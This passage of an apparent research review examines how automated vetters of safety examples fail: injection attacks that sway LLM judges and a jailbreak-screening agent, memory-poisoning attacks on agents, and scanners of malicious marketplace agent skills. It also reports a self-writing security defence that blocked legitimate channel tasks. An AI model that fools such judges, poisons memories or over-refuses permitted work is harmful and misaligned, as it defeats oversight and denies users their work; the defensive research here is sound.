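Judges are easier to manipulate on some tasks than on others. Li and colleagues averaged the results of three attacks on four judges. The judges chose the poor answer in 62% to 74% of cases for summaries and code generation, but in only 28% to 31% for reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge. They suggest that vague criteria, such as relevance and completeness, make superficial changes harder to distinguish from real quality. If so, it may help to replace "Is this response safe?" with narrower questions, such as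 whether the response names a dangerous ingredient or gives a working step. Narrow questions still wouldn't catch every attack, since an entry can mislead a model without containing any instruction, odd formatting or plainly harmful detail.

### Prompt injection against a screening agent

GuardrailAgent provides the closest direct measurement of a manipulated vetter. Chang and colleagues added five standard types of injected text to jailbreak prompts that GuardrailAgent's input agent had to screen. The injected text was meant to make the agent answer "uncertain" instead of identifying the jailbreak.

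The simplest type of injection left the agent's detection rate at its usual 93.1%. Another type lowered it to 92.0%, two more to 89.3%, and a combination of several to 85.9%. Chang and colleagues say none of the injections could reliably control the agent's verdict. They attribute most of the drop to the added text, which made the prompts look less like known jailbreaks.

This is a good result compared with those for judges that grade quality. Still, the combined attack roughly doubled the agent's misses, from 69 to 141 of every 1,000 jailbreaks. A miss counts the same whether the agent obeyed the injected text or the text merely hid the jailbreak. It isn't clear how many of the extra misses were dangerous, because the added text could also have weakened the jailbreaks, and the results of this test don't include how often the jailbreaks succeeded against the protected model.

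The agent had some protection that another vetter might lack. Part of its evidence came from similarity scores, which don't respond to instructions. The system also put markers around each prompt to separate it from the agent's instructions. Chang and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the markers, so we can't tell whether the markers helped.

The attack was also fairly weak, because the injected text was fixed in advance and not adjusted to the agent's responses. The agent ran only on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack aimed for a verdict of "uncertain", but someone attacking a library would gain more from "safe". If uncertain candidates go to a person, the attack would create work for reviewers but wouldn't get anything admitted.

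Screening live prompts is easier than vetting demonstrations in one important way, because GuardrailAgent can treat anything that closely resembles a jailbreak as hostile. A vetter must distinguish a jailbreak with a good response from the same jailbreak with a bad one. The result is encouraging for automatic screening, but it doesn't show that an agent could vet demonstrations under attack.

### Separating the candidate from the instructions

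Li and colleagues tested eight defences on translation. Without a defence, the attack success rate was usually about 60%. The table gives this rate with each defence and, in the last column, the share of normal performance preserved, both in percent. For the three defences that detect attacks, the last column is the share of harmless inputs they accepted. For the other five, it measures how well the judge's ordinary scores were preserved.

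| Defence | Attack success | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Divide words into different tokens | 16.8 | 29.7 |
| Flag improbable passages | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| Have a language model look for attacks | 27.3 | 66.7 |
| Flag text that is improbable overall | 27.7 | 43.3 |
| Separate instructions and data by a structured format | 59.8 | 84.1 |
| Put markers around the answer | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Warn the judge about attacks | 61.8 | 93.0 |
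| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8 | 92.2 |

The defences that preserved normal performance did little to stop the attacks. Markers show a judge where the untrusted text begins and ends, but they can't prevent it from following an instruction in that text. The structured format did slightly better, improving on its own baseline by 6.5 points. This adaptation changed only the input, and a model trained to respect the separation might do better.

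Using a language model to look for attacks offered the best balance, but it rejected a third of harmless inputs. In the earlier example with 980 sound candidates, that would mean about 327 false rejections, compared with 49 for the original vetter. The number could be higher for a real library because its sound candidates contain jailbreaks. These rates varied a lot between languages, so they are only a rough guide.

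None of the attackers in this experiment knew which defence they faced. An attacker who can submit many candidates and see which ones pass might work it out, so even the better results in the table may not hold against such an attacker.

### Fixed formats and better prompts

A developer may also require the judge to answer in a fixed format, such as "safe" or "unsafe" with no other text. This limits what an attacker can make the judge write and prevents other software from mistaking a long explanation for a command. It does not stop an attacker from manipulating the judge into answering "safe", because that answer is permitted.

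Specifying how a judge should give its verdict does little to guarantee that it will resist manipulation. Li and colleagues tested three common prompt templates, all of which specify this. Under one type of attack, Mistral-7B chose the poor translation 37.5% of the time with one template and 96.3% with another. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate ranged from zero to 73.3%, depending on the template.

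The content of the prompt made a bigger difference. Li and colleagues searched for a better combination of instructions and found a prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer first, compare it with the answers under review, and explain its reasoning before choosing. With this prompt, Mistral's figure fell from 96.3% to 14.2%. They had designed the prompt using only this attack, one pair of languages and a different judge, so its success on Mistral and against two other attacks is a good sign.

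A vetter could similarly write its own refusal of the disguised request before reading the candidate's response. It might then notice material that a refusal doesn't need. However, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may rely too much on its own answer, so the developer would have to check that the vetter still examines the candidate's response.

### Judges trained for the task

Training a model to judge doesn't necessarily make it resistant to manipulation. In Li and colleagues' comparison, attacks succeeded on average 75.6% of the time against general open models and 75.5% against models trained as judges. They also shifted the trained judges' scores about twice as far, by 0.28 compared with 0.13. JudgeLM-13B, a trained judge, was the most resistant model by attack success rate, but its rate ranged from 27% to 96% depending on the attack.

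Training against a known weakness can work much better. Zhao and colleagues trained judges on nearly empty answers labelled as wrong. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, this reduced false acceptances to almost zero, and the judges remained about as good as GPT-4o at ordinary verdicts. A library's developer could do the same with apologetic responses that contain partial help. But such training targets attacks that somebody has already noticed. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* show that specialised safety training doesn't ensure accuracy on unfamiliar responses.

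### How much a second judge helps

If one judge is unreliable, a developer might use two and admit a candidate only if both approve. Suppose each judge misses 10% of harmful candidates. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the second judge misses 60% of the candidates that the first misses, both will miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The second judge then removes 40% of the false admissions instead of 90%.

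The rule also increases false rejections, because either judge can block a candidate. The table uses the earlier example of 20 harmful and 980 sound candidates, where each judge wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The last row assumes the same 60% overlap for both kinds of error.

| | Harmful candidates admitted | Sound candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2 | 49 |
| Two judges, independent errors | 0.2 | 96 |
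| Two judges, 60% overlap | 1.2 | 69 |

In both cases, the second judge wrongly rejects another 25 or so sound candidates for each harmful one it keeps out. It keeps out fewer harmful candidates when the judges' errors overlap.

The difference is larger for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A second judge lowers the chance of success in ten attempts from the earlier 65% to about 10% if the judges' errors are independent, but only to 46% with the 60% overlap.

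### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The 60% in this example is an assumption, but studies of other tasks suggest that substantial overlap is normal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

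A vetter needs to know how often a second judge is wrong when the first is, which these percentages don't quite measure. If judges decide only between safe and unsafe, two mistaken judges always agree because there is only one wrong answer. Still, the multiple-choice results show that models share misconceptions and don't just fail at random.

Choosing judges from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Higher accuracy raised it more. Their fitted formula implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. A developer who picks the two most accurate judges available may therefore get two that tend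 to make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. To measure this, they compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. For a simple right-or-wrong verdict, the measure reduces to

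κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors are independent. In the example with 60% overlap, both judges are right about 86% of harmful candidates and wrong about 6%, so c_obs is 92%. By chance it would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. This makes κ about 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones.

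Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. The nine judges marked other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. If one model drafts a library's refusals and a similar model vets them, the vetter may miss the same faults as the drafter.

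*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers more direct evidence about safety verdicts. Three of its judges misjudged 41% to 49% of responses overall, but 70% to 83% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. On some subjects, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. The responses in the study were unusually difficult, so judges' errors may overlap less on ordinary candidates, but difficult candidates are the reason for having a second judge.

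### Votes, vetoes and other kinds of check

Adding judges and taking a majority vote can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

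Letting any one judge veto a candidate would catch problems that only one judge notices, but it can also reject many sound candidates. If each of 15 judges wrongly rejected 5% of sound candidates and their errors were independent, at least one would object to 54% of sound candidates. Overlapping errors would reduce that figure, but also the benefit of having so many judges. A developer could instead send candidates to a person whenever the judges disagree. This would catch many individual mistakes, but not those that all the judges share.

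Using several judges together seems to help more against manipulation than against ordinary error. Maloyan and Namiot found that attackers could evade single defences 32% to 67% of the time, but that committees of seven different models lowered attack success to as little as 10% to 19%. This may be because injected text often depends on the quirks of one model, whereas a confusing response can mislead many. But they also found that attacks developed on one open model worked on others 50% to 63% of the time. An attacker who knows which models are on a committee could also try to fool them all.

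Testing how a candidate demonstration affects the protected model may add more than another judge would. A red-teaming agent can attack the model with and without the candidate and compare which attacks succeed. An instruction hidden in the candidate can't directly change these results in the way it can change the verdict of a judge that reads it. The agent still needs a judge to score the model's answers, but that judge doesn't have to read the candidate. The model could copy the hidden instruction into its answers, so the developer should check for this too.

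To measure how much two checks' misses overlap, a developer needs to know how often the second check misses harmful examples that the first missed. If the first check misses 10% of harmful examples, it takes about 1,000 labelled harmful examples to find 100 misses, which is enough to estimate a 60% overlap to within about ten percentage points. A better first check requires more examples, about 10,000 if its miss rate is 1%.

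## Agent memories that store misleading examples

Most of the attacks on judges described above put something odd in the text, such as a hidden instruction or stray symbols. But an example can do harm even when everything in it is true and harmless, which leaves a judge little to find. The best evidence for this comes from agents with long-term memory, which save records of their work and consult them in later tasks. In these memories, as in a safety-demonstration library, outside text becomes guidance that a model trusts.

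### How agents fill their memories

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into facts (such as a user's preferences), experiences (past tasks and how they turned out) and procedures (steps to reuse). Experiences most resemble safety demonstrations, because the agent reuses what worked before.

An agent may save something because a text tells it to, or because its standing instructions are to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill. Dash and colleagues found that once the model decides to save an entry, typically nothing checks it before it is stored. The standing instructions are often vague, and the summaries mix the user's words with text from web pages. If an agent revises its own skills, it may treat every error-free run as evidence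 that each step was right.

The tests covered two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Hostile text in documents, emails and tool results produced a bad memory entry in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Those entries then influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Averaged over the types of attack, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes succeeded at both stages.

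Hermes saves to memory more readily than OpenClaw. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. False facts that contained no instruction got into OpenClaw's memory 8% of the time and into Hermes's 65% of the time. A strict policy on what to save therefore seems to help a lot, although this comparison covers only two agents on one model.

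### When true records teach a wrong rule

Suppose an assistant looks after the plants in an office, and its memory holds three records of cacti that did well when it watered them once a month. All three records are true, and none contains an instruction. But if the assistant condenses them into the rule "water office plants once a month", the ferns will die. A judge that checked each record for truth, safety and hidden instructions would pass all three.

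*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for failures of this kind. It distinguishes five things an attacker might change, and the table applies these to the plants. The last two columns give the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the change produced the wrong behaviour, as an average over six models and as a range.

| What changes | In the plant example | Average | Range |
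|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Someone writes the monthly rule straight into memory | 56 | 20–91 |
| Evidence | Someone adds invented records of ferns that did well | 55 | 19–79 |
| Scope | The records are real but come only from cacti | 62 | 47–71 |
| Selection | The memory keeps the cactus records and drops the fern records | 67 | 52–84 |
| Order | The assistant processes the same records in another order | 68 | 37–95 |

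The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version of the same situation. A model forms a memory from each version and then answers the same questions. Pan and colleagues counted only questions that the model got right both with no memory and with the clean memory, so the rates measure how often the poisoned memory made the model fail questions it could otherwise answer. All six models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5, had higher average rates when they answered in their own words.

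Real records that covered too narrow a range of situations did about as much damage as invented ones. The exact ranking means little, because each model had its own set of questions that could be counted. The experiments also don't show how easily an attacker could control which records a real agent keeps or the order in which it processes them.

The damage from narrow records was easy to overlook. With the poisoned memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly on 99% of questions within the records' original scope, but on only 27% outside it. Someone who tested the plant rule on more cacti would find nothing wrong. A vetter that tests a refusal only against the attack that prompted it could likewise miss over-refusal.

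The selection results suggest that an attacker could damage a library without getting any bad entries admitted. DeepSeek behaved correctly 29% of the time when it formed its memory from the poisoned selection, and 96% of the time when it used all the available records. If an attacker could make a vetter reject helpful answers to harmless requests, the remaining entries would all be sound, but nearly all of them would be refusals.

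The order results probably apply less well to a library, which normally keeps its entries separate. In MemForm, the agent merges its records into a policy, and the effect of order depended on how it merged them. The order in which software shows a library's entries to the model can still matter.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had only an ordinary user's access and tried to teach an agent over-broad lessons. The attacker supplied correct solutions to unusual problems and presented them so that the agent would adopt the method as a general rule. A GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy in mathematics fell from 99% with a normal memory to 29% with the attacker's examples in memory, compared with 96% with no memory. On tasks with tools, accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of task.

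### A security rule that blocked ordinary work

The hypothetical spreadsheet attack described earlier relies on the same kind of mistake, because the defence attributes a request's harm to its harmless format. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested a similar attack on SED, a defence that writes its own rules after an attack, as Hu and Hooi's rule memory does.

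Researchers hid an instruction in text that an agent would read, and the agent added an outsider to a private chat channel. SED correctly judged this harmful and wrote a rule against it, but the rule could also cover adding people to channels in general. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks over ten runs. After a single attack, it completed 18, and about half in a second batch of runs. It still did unrelated tasks perfectly and blocked the original attack, so a developer who monitored only attack success would have seen no problem.

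The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. Three newer models, including Kimi-K3, didn't obey it, so SED had no attack to learn from. But even without an attacker, SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions harmful, and the system then wrote rules against them.

Noor and Jiang's remedy was to test each rule before saving it. A model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, and the software checks whether the rule would reject them. It also checks whether the rule is limited to requests from untrusted sources. If the rule is too broad, a model narrows it, at most twice, and the software confirms that the narrowed rule still detects the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, nine were successfully narrowed, and one stayed too broad.

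This is the closest tested equivalent to the over-refusal check proposed earlier for red-teaming agents. It substantially reduced over-refusal but didn't eliminate it. Such a test can therefore work, but one defence and five legitimate tasks are too few to estimate how often it would.

### How far one bad entry reaches

A stored entry does harm only if the software retrieves it and the model acts on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured storage, retrieval and action separately in five memory systems. They joined office, travel, banking and chat tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. Only memory carried information from one session's conversation to the next. Hostile text appeared once, in a tool's result. After that session, a judge checked whether the memory contained the text or its meaning. In each later session, the researchers recorded whether the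 system retrieved it and whether the agent carried out the attacker's aim.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna as percentages. The first four columns of numbers cover 93 sequences of similar tasks, with hostile text that another model had revised to suit each memory system. The last column covers mixed tasks, with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

| Memory system | Bad entry stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected | Later tasks affected, long history |
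|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 44 | 71 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 9 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 46 | 51 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 21 | 40 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 30 | 67 | 5.3 |

Without the revision, the hostile text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks. Four of the systems stored the text nearly every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, can store a whole episode but returns short facts about how things are related, and these often omit the hostile text.

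The last column is fairly reassuring because it suggests that a large store of harmless entries can crowd out a bad one. But small rates per task can add up, as with Memora, where the 5.3% of tasks were spread over 45% of the sequences. MemoryDojo's hostile text contained an instruction, so the results show how long such an entry can remain active, but not how long a true but misleading record would.

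### What screening misses

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. Some cases had a single, openly harmful memory entry. Others had several innocent-looking entries that did harm only in combination, or one entry that stayed inactive until a particular situation arose. The table gives the percentage of later answers that matched the attacker's aim.

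| Defence | All cases | One openly bad entry | Harm in combination | Inactive until triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Judge before storage | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Memory sanitization | 27.3 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Ranking by reliability of source | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Several defences together | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

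*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes memory sanitization as giving each entry a trust score before storage and filtering entries by that score at retrieval. None of the defences in the table lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than 1.5 points.

Screening did almost nothing in MemForm, although it looks quite effective in the results above. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a judge lowered the average rate of wrong behaviour from 58.8% to 57.5%, and sanitization lowered it to 58.5%. The best of five defences lowered it to 50.6%, mostly by reducing the effect of order. Screening probably failed partly because many of MemForm's records are true, so there is nothing in them to reject. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also failed to stop rules written straight into memory. Those rules may have looked reasonable.

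False statements are hard to screen out for the same reason. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 of them to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents, and the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. The system's screen, which caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, rejected none of the 360. A screen can't detect that a user has 20 playlists and not 15 unless it already has the correct number. Most safety demonstrations don't depend on such facts, but a report that some format is a new jailbreak does, and a vetter can't confirm that report by reading it alone.

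Detectors built for prompt injection have a similar weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 84% of attacks with visible warning signs but only 43% of those without. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve it.

Screening at least adds little overhead. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attack present. Together they increased the agent's token use by 4.5%. The test detected no loss of accuracy, although it could have missed a loss of a few points. A judge that screened each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250 messages.

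*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) recommends a second screen at retrieval for entries that get past the first. Bhowmik's version dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, so 15% of questions lost at least one memory. In a blind audit of 50 of these decisions, 48 were not justified by the memory's content. This judge may have raised more false alarms because it saw only short extracts, without the conversation they came from. A vetter that sees the whole candidate and its history should have an easier task in this respect. However, a library's false rejection rate could be much higher than 0.4%, because its sound candidates often contain attacks.

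### The cost of distrusting a source

If a screen can't judge an entry from its text, the software can instead rank entries partly by where they came from. Karunanidhi tested this on a memory product from his own company. The software adds a similarity score times a weight w_s to a trust score times a weight w_t. A bad entry from an untrusted source can outrank a good one only if its advantage in similarity is greater than

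w_t × (difference in trust) / w_s.

The difference in trust was 0.7. With the product's original weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this difference could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence had no measurable effect. With weights of 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, the limit rose to 0.54, and accuracy recovered from 30% to 48%.

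The stronger setting performed very poorly when good information came from an untrusted source. When Karunanidhi labelled the true answers as untrusted and added no false statements, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, and the software retrieved no relevant records for any of the 120 questions. A library that treated anonymous reports this way might never use the first examples of a new attack.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted sources, but he hasn't tested this. A library that shows a model four examples could take at most one from contributors without a track record. These contributors could still supply a good example, but they could not fill all four places with bad ones.

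A source label also has to stay attached when a model rewrites the content. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own work, and the record of which page it came from is lost. The same could happen when a developer's model turns an anonymous report into 100 examples and the library records only the model as their author.

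### Removing an entry after admission

Every vetter misses some harmful entries, and these accumulate unless someone removes them. The vetter in the earlier example admitted two harmful entries from 1,000 candidates. If 1,000 candidates arrive each month, the library will hold 24 harmful entries after a year. A vetter that missed half as many would still admit 12. If the developer kept the original vetter but found and removed a quarter of the harmful entries each month, the library would never hold more than eight.

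Removing bad entries works well when the developer knows which ones to remove. Gao and colleagues took the bad entries out of what the agent had retrieved and ran the same task again. This turned 96% of the bad answers into clean ones when a single entry was openly bad, 92% when the entry had been inactive until triggered, and 89% when several entries were harmful in combination. In the combined cases, they had to remove the whole group.

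A developer who sees a bad answer usually won't know which entry caused it. If the library shows the model four examples, there are only 15 ways to remove one or more of them, so software could try them all. This requires a log of which examples the model saw. Someone also has to notice the bad answer, which is harder when the model refuses unnecessarily and the user just gives up.

Deleting the original entry from an agent's memory may not remove all the hostile text. In MemoryDojo, the text spread to new entries or to older ones that the system rewrote. Depending on the memory system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the revised hostile text got at least some of it from these entries. Yang and colleagues left retrieved memories out of each new record to limit copying, so a system that saves everything the agent sees could spread the text further.

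Misleading examples are easier to trace and remove in a curated library than in an agent's memory. Agents write to memory continuously and in many forms, while a library's entries share one format, and software can give each entry an identifier and record its source when it is added. Karunanidhi recorded the identifier of every entry he injected, so he could restore the memory exactly to its earlier state. A library's developer could likewise withdraw every example that came from a bad report.

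Removing examples can go wrong in the same ways as admitting them. An attacker who can't add a bad example might report a good one as harmful, and a process that automatically deletes reported entries would then remove the protection it provided. The developer could disable a suspect entry without deleting it, test the library with and without it, and restore it if the report is false.

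## Automated screening of public agent-skill marketplaces

Agents typically store memories without checking them first, but several public marketplaces for agent skills scan what strangers submit. An agent skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions for a particular kind of task, and sometimes scripts. An agent normally sees only the skill's name and a short description at first. If these suit the task, it loads the full instructions and follows them, with the same access to files and accounts as its user.

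Public agent-skill marketplaces are probably the largest working example of automated vetting for guidance that strangers write. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, held over 67,000 skills at the end of May 2026. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign that had spread hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub. According to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, early findings of this kind prompted ClawHub to start scanning skills.

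### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describes how ClawHub screens skills. A static scanner searches each skill for known patterns, such as code that reads passwords. VirusTotal checks the files with about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to look for risky instructions, such as a request for more access than the task needs. A judge called ClawScan, which nearly always ran on GPT-5.5, then weighs these results alongside ClawHub's information about the skill's origin and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

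Of 67,453 skills, ClawScan labelled 25,504 (38%) suspicious and 206 (0.3%) malicious. The three scanners rarely agreed. For any two of them, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged. All three flagged only 468 skills, and 82% of flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners' different targets, since an antivirus engine looks for harmful files and SkillSpector mainly examines what a skill's instructions call for. If so, a rule that blocked a skill only when all three flagged it would miss most of what each scanner is designed to detect.

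### Why a flag rate isn't an error rate

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on ClawHub and on Skills.sh, which lists skills stored on GitHub. The researchers collected the marketplaces' own scan results in March 2026 and ran two more scans, one with GPT-5.3 and one with a Cisco scanner. The table gives the percentage of skills that each scanner flagged.

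| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93 | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.20 | – |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8 | 27.28 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74 | 14.04 |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76 |
| Snyk | – | 7.69 |
| Socket | – | 3.79 |

Scanners with similar flag rates can still flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues measured agreement on 27,111 Skills.sh skills that all five scanners had analysed. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

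The rates also don't show which scanner is best. With p again as the harmful share, c as the catch rate and r as the false alarm rate, the flag rate is

pc + (1 − p)r.

A scanner could flag 41.93% of skills because many are malicious or because it wrongly flags many sound ones. If 40% of skills were malicious, a scanner that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the rest would produce this rate. If only 1% were malicious, a scanner that caught them all would have to flag 41% of the sound skills to reach it. Telling these cases apart requires labeling a sample of skills, including some that the scanner passed.

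The share of skills flagged also depends on the threshold. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected 84,560 SkillSpector reports from ClawHub. SkillSpector reported at least a low-level concern about 91.4% of skills and a high-level concern about 50.4%, and it recommended against installing 45.8%. Many of these flags may correctly identify a risk in a skill that isn't malicious, such as a password manager, which has to read passwords.

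*After the Party* (2026) compared scanners with a reference standard for skills in OpenClaw's registry. The scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills they should have flagged. A majority vote couldn't replace the reference standard, which fits the earlier evidence that judges often make the same mistakes.

### What the surrounding project explains

Scanners usually examine a skill by itself, but many skills belong to larger software projects. A skill that opens network connections looks odd if you don't know it's part of a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged as serious, and had a model compare each one with the documentation and code around it. They had to leave out ClawHub because its skills don't come with a GitHub project.

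Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the software could reuse parts of the prompt. Two researchers then inspected a random sample of 20 flagged projects. Two of the projects had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 harmless.

This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, but 0.52% is probably too low an estimate of the share of flagged skills that were malicious. Even with 18 out of 18 projects harmless, the true malicious share could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. A case remained suspicious only if its project looked suspicious as a whole, so one bad skill in a respectable project could pass. The model read at most three code files per project and 100 lines of each. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the check could write a convincing project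 around a malicious skill.

For a demonstration library, the equivalent context would be the contributor's earlier submissions and the conversation in which someone first saw the jailbreak. A vetter should give more weight to context that the contributor can't write, such as the developer's own logs.

### Confirmed attacks

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelled dataset of malicious skills. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two registries that didn't vet submissions. They used pattern rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 for closer study, then ran each in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two reviewers examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other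 605 were legitimate tools, such as software for testing a company's security.

The true number of malicious skills was probably higher. The researchers never ran the 94,000 skills that matched no pattern. They reviewed 413 of the candidates they had run but not confirmed, and 93% of these contained triggers that hadn't activated within the 60-second test. It isn't clear how many of these skills were harmful.

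However, some of the 157 may not have been malicious. When Yang and colleagues relabelled them, they confirmed only 95 as malicious, classified 34 as benign, and judged the remaining 28 either risky without bad intent or too unclear to classify. So even people who could study a skill at length disagreed about a fair number of cases. Liu and colleagues count the registries' removal of all 157 as independent support for their labels, but the operators may simply have trusted a detailed report from security researchers.

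*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) reports on scans of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk. Of these, 534 had at least one critical warning. The researchers manually confirmed 76 malicious payloads but didn't have time to review every flag. If all 76 were among the 534, at least 14% of the critical flags were correct, but the exact share is unknown without a full review.

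The researchers also report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. This doesn't show how many malicious skills the detectors missed, because the researchers found those skills by reviewing what the detectors flagged. The detectors raised no critical warnings on the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. This is a good sign, but popular skills are probably easier to clear than new ones from unknown authors.

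### Reading only the important passages

A judge that reads every skill in full can be expensive, and it may overlook one bad instruction among pages of good ones. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents Locate-and-Judge, a system meant to solve both problems. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. The premise is that a hidden instruction can work only if the model attends to it.

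The software splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs and code blocks. A small model with half a billion parameters reads the whole skill, followed by a request to work out which instructions matter. For each token i, the software calculates A_i, the average attention that the tokens of this final request pay to it. The score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σ A_i, summed over the tokens i in s.

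A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then estimates the probability that each of the five highest-scoring passages is malicious. The system flags the skill if any of these probabilities is high enough.

In a laboratory test with 21 malicious and 120 benign skills, Locate-and-Judge raised no false alarms but caught only 11 of the malicious ones. The same judge caught 10 when it scored every passage, so scoring only the five selected passages didn't reduce accuracy. Those five included the malicious passage in 86% of cases, so the judge often received it but failed to flag it.

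Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. The judge cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 for having it read every skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills:

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive security tools | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The reported precision of 83% is based only on the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms, and excludes the disputed skills. If every disputed skill were harmless, precision would be 47%. The reviewers had three and five years of experience in computer security, so a third of the cases probably stayed in dispute because they were hard to judge.

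Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, and the full reading found 81. These figures can't show how many malicious skills both methods missed. The difference was largest among the 82 skills that disguised their purpose, of which Locate-and-Judge found 68 and the full reading found 37. The paper suggests that pages of innocent text distracted the judge. A vetter for safety demonstrations could have the same problem with a long response that contains one dangerous step.

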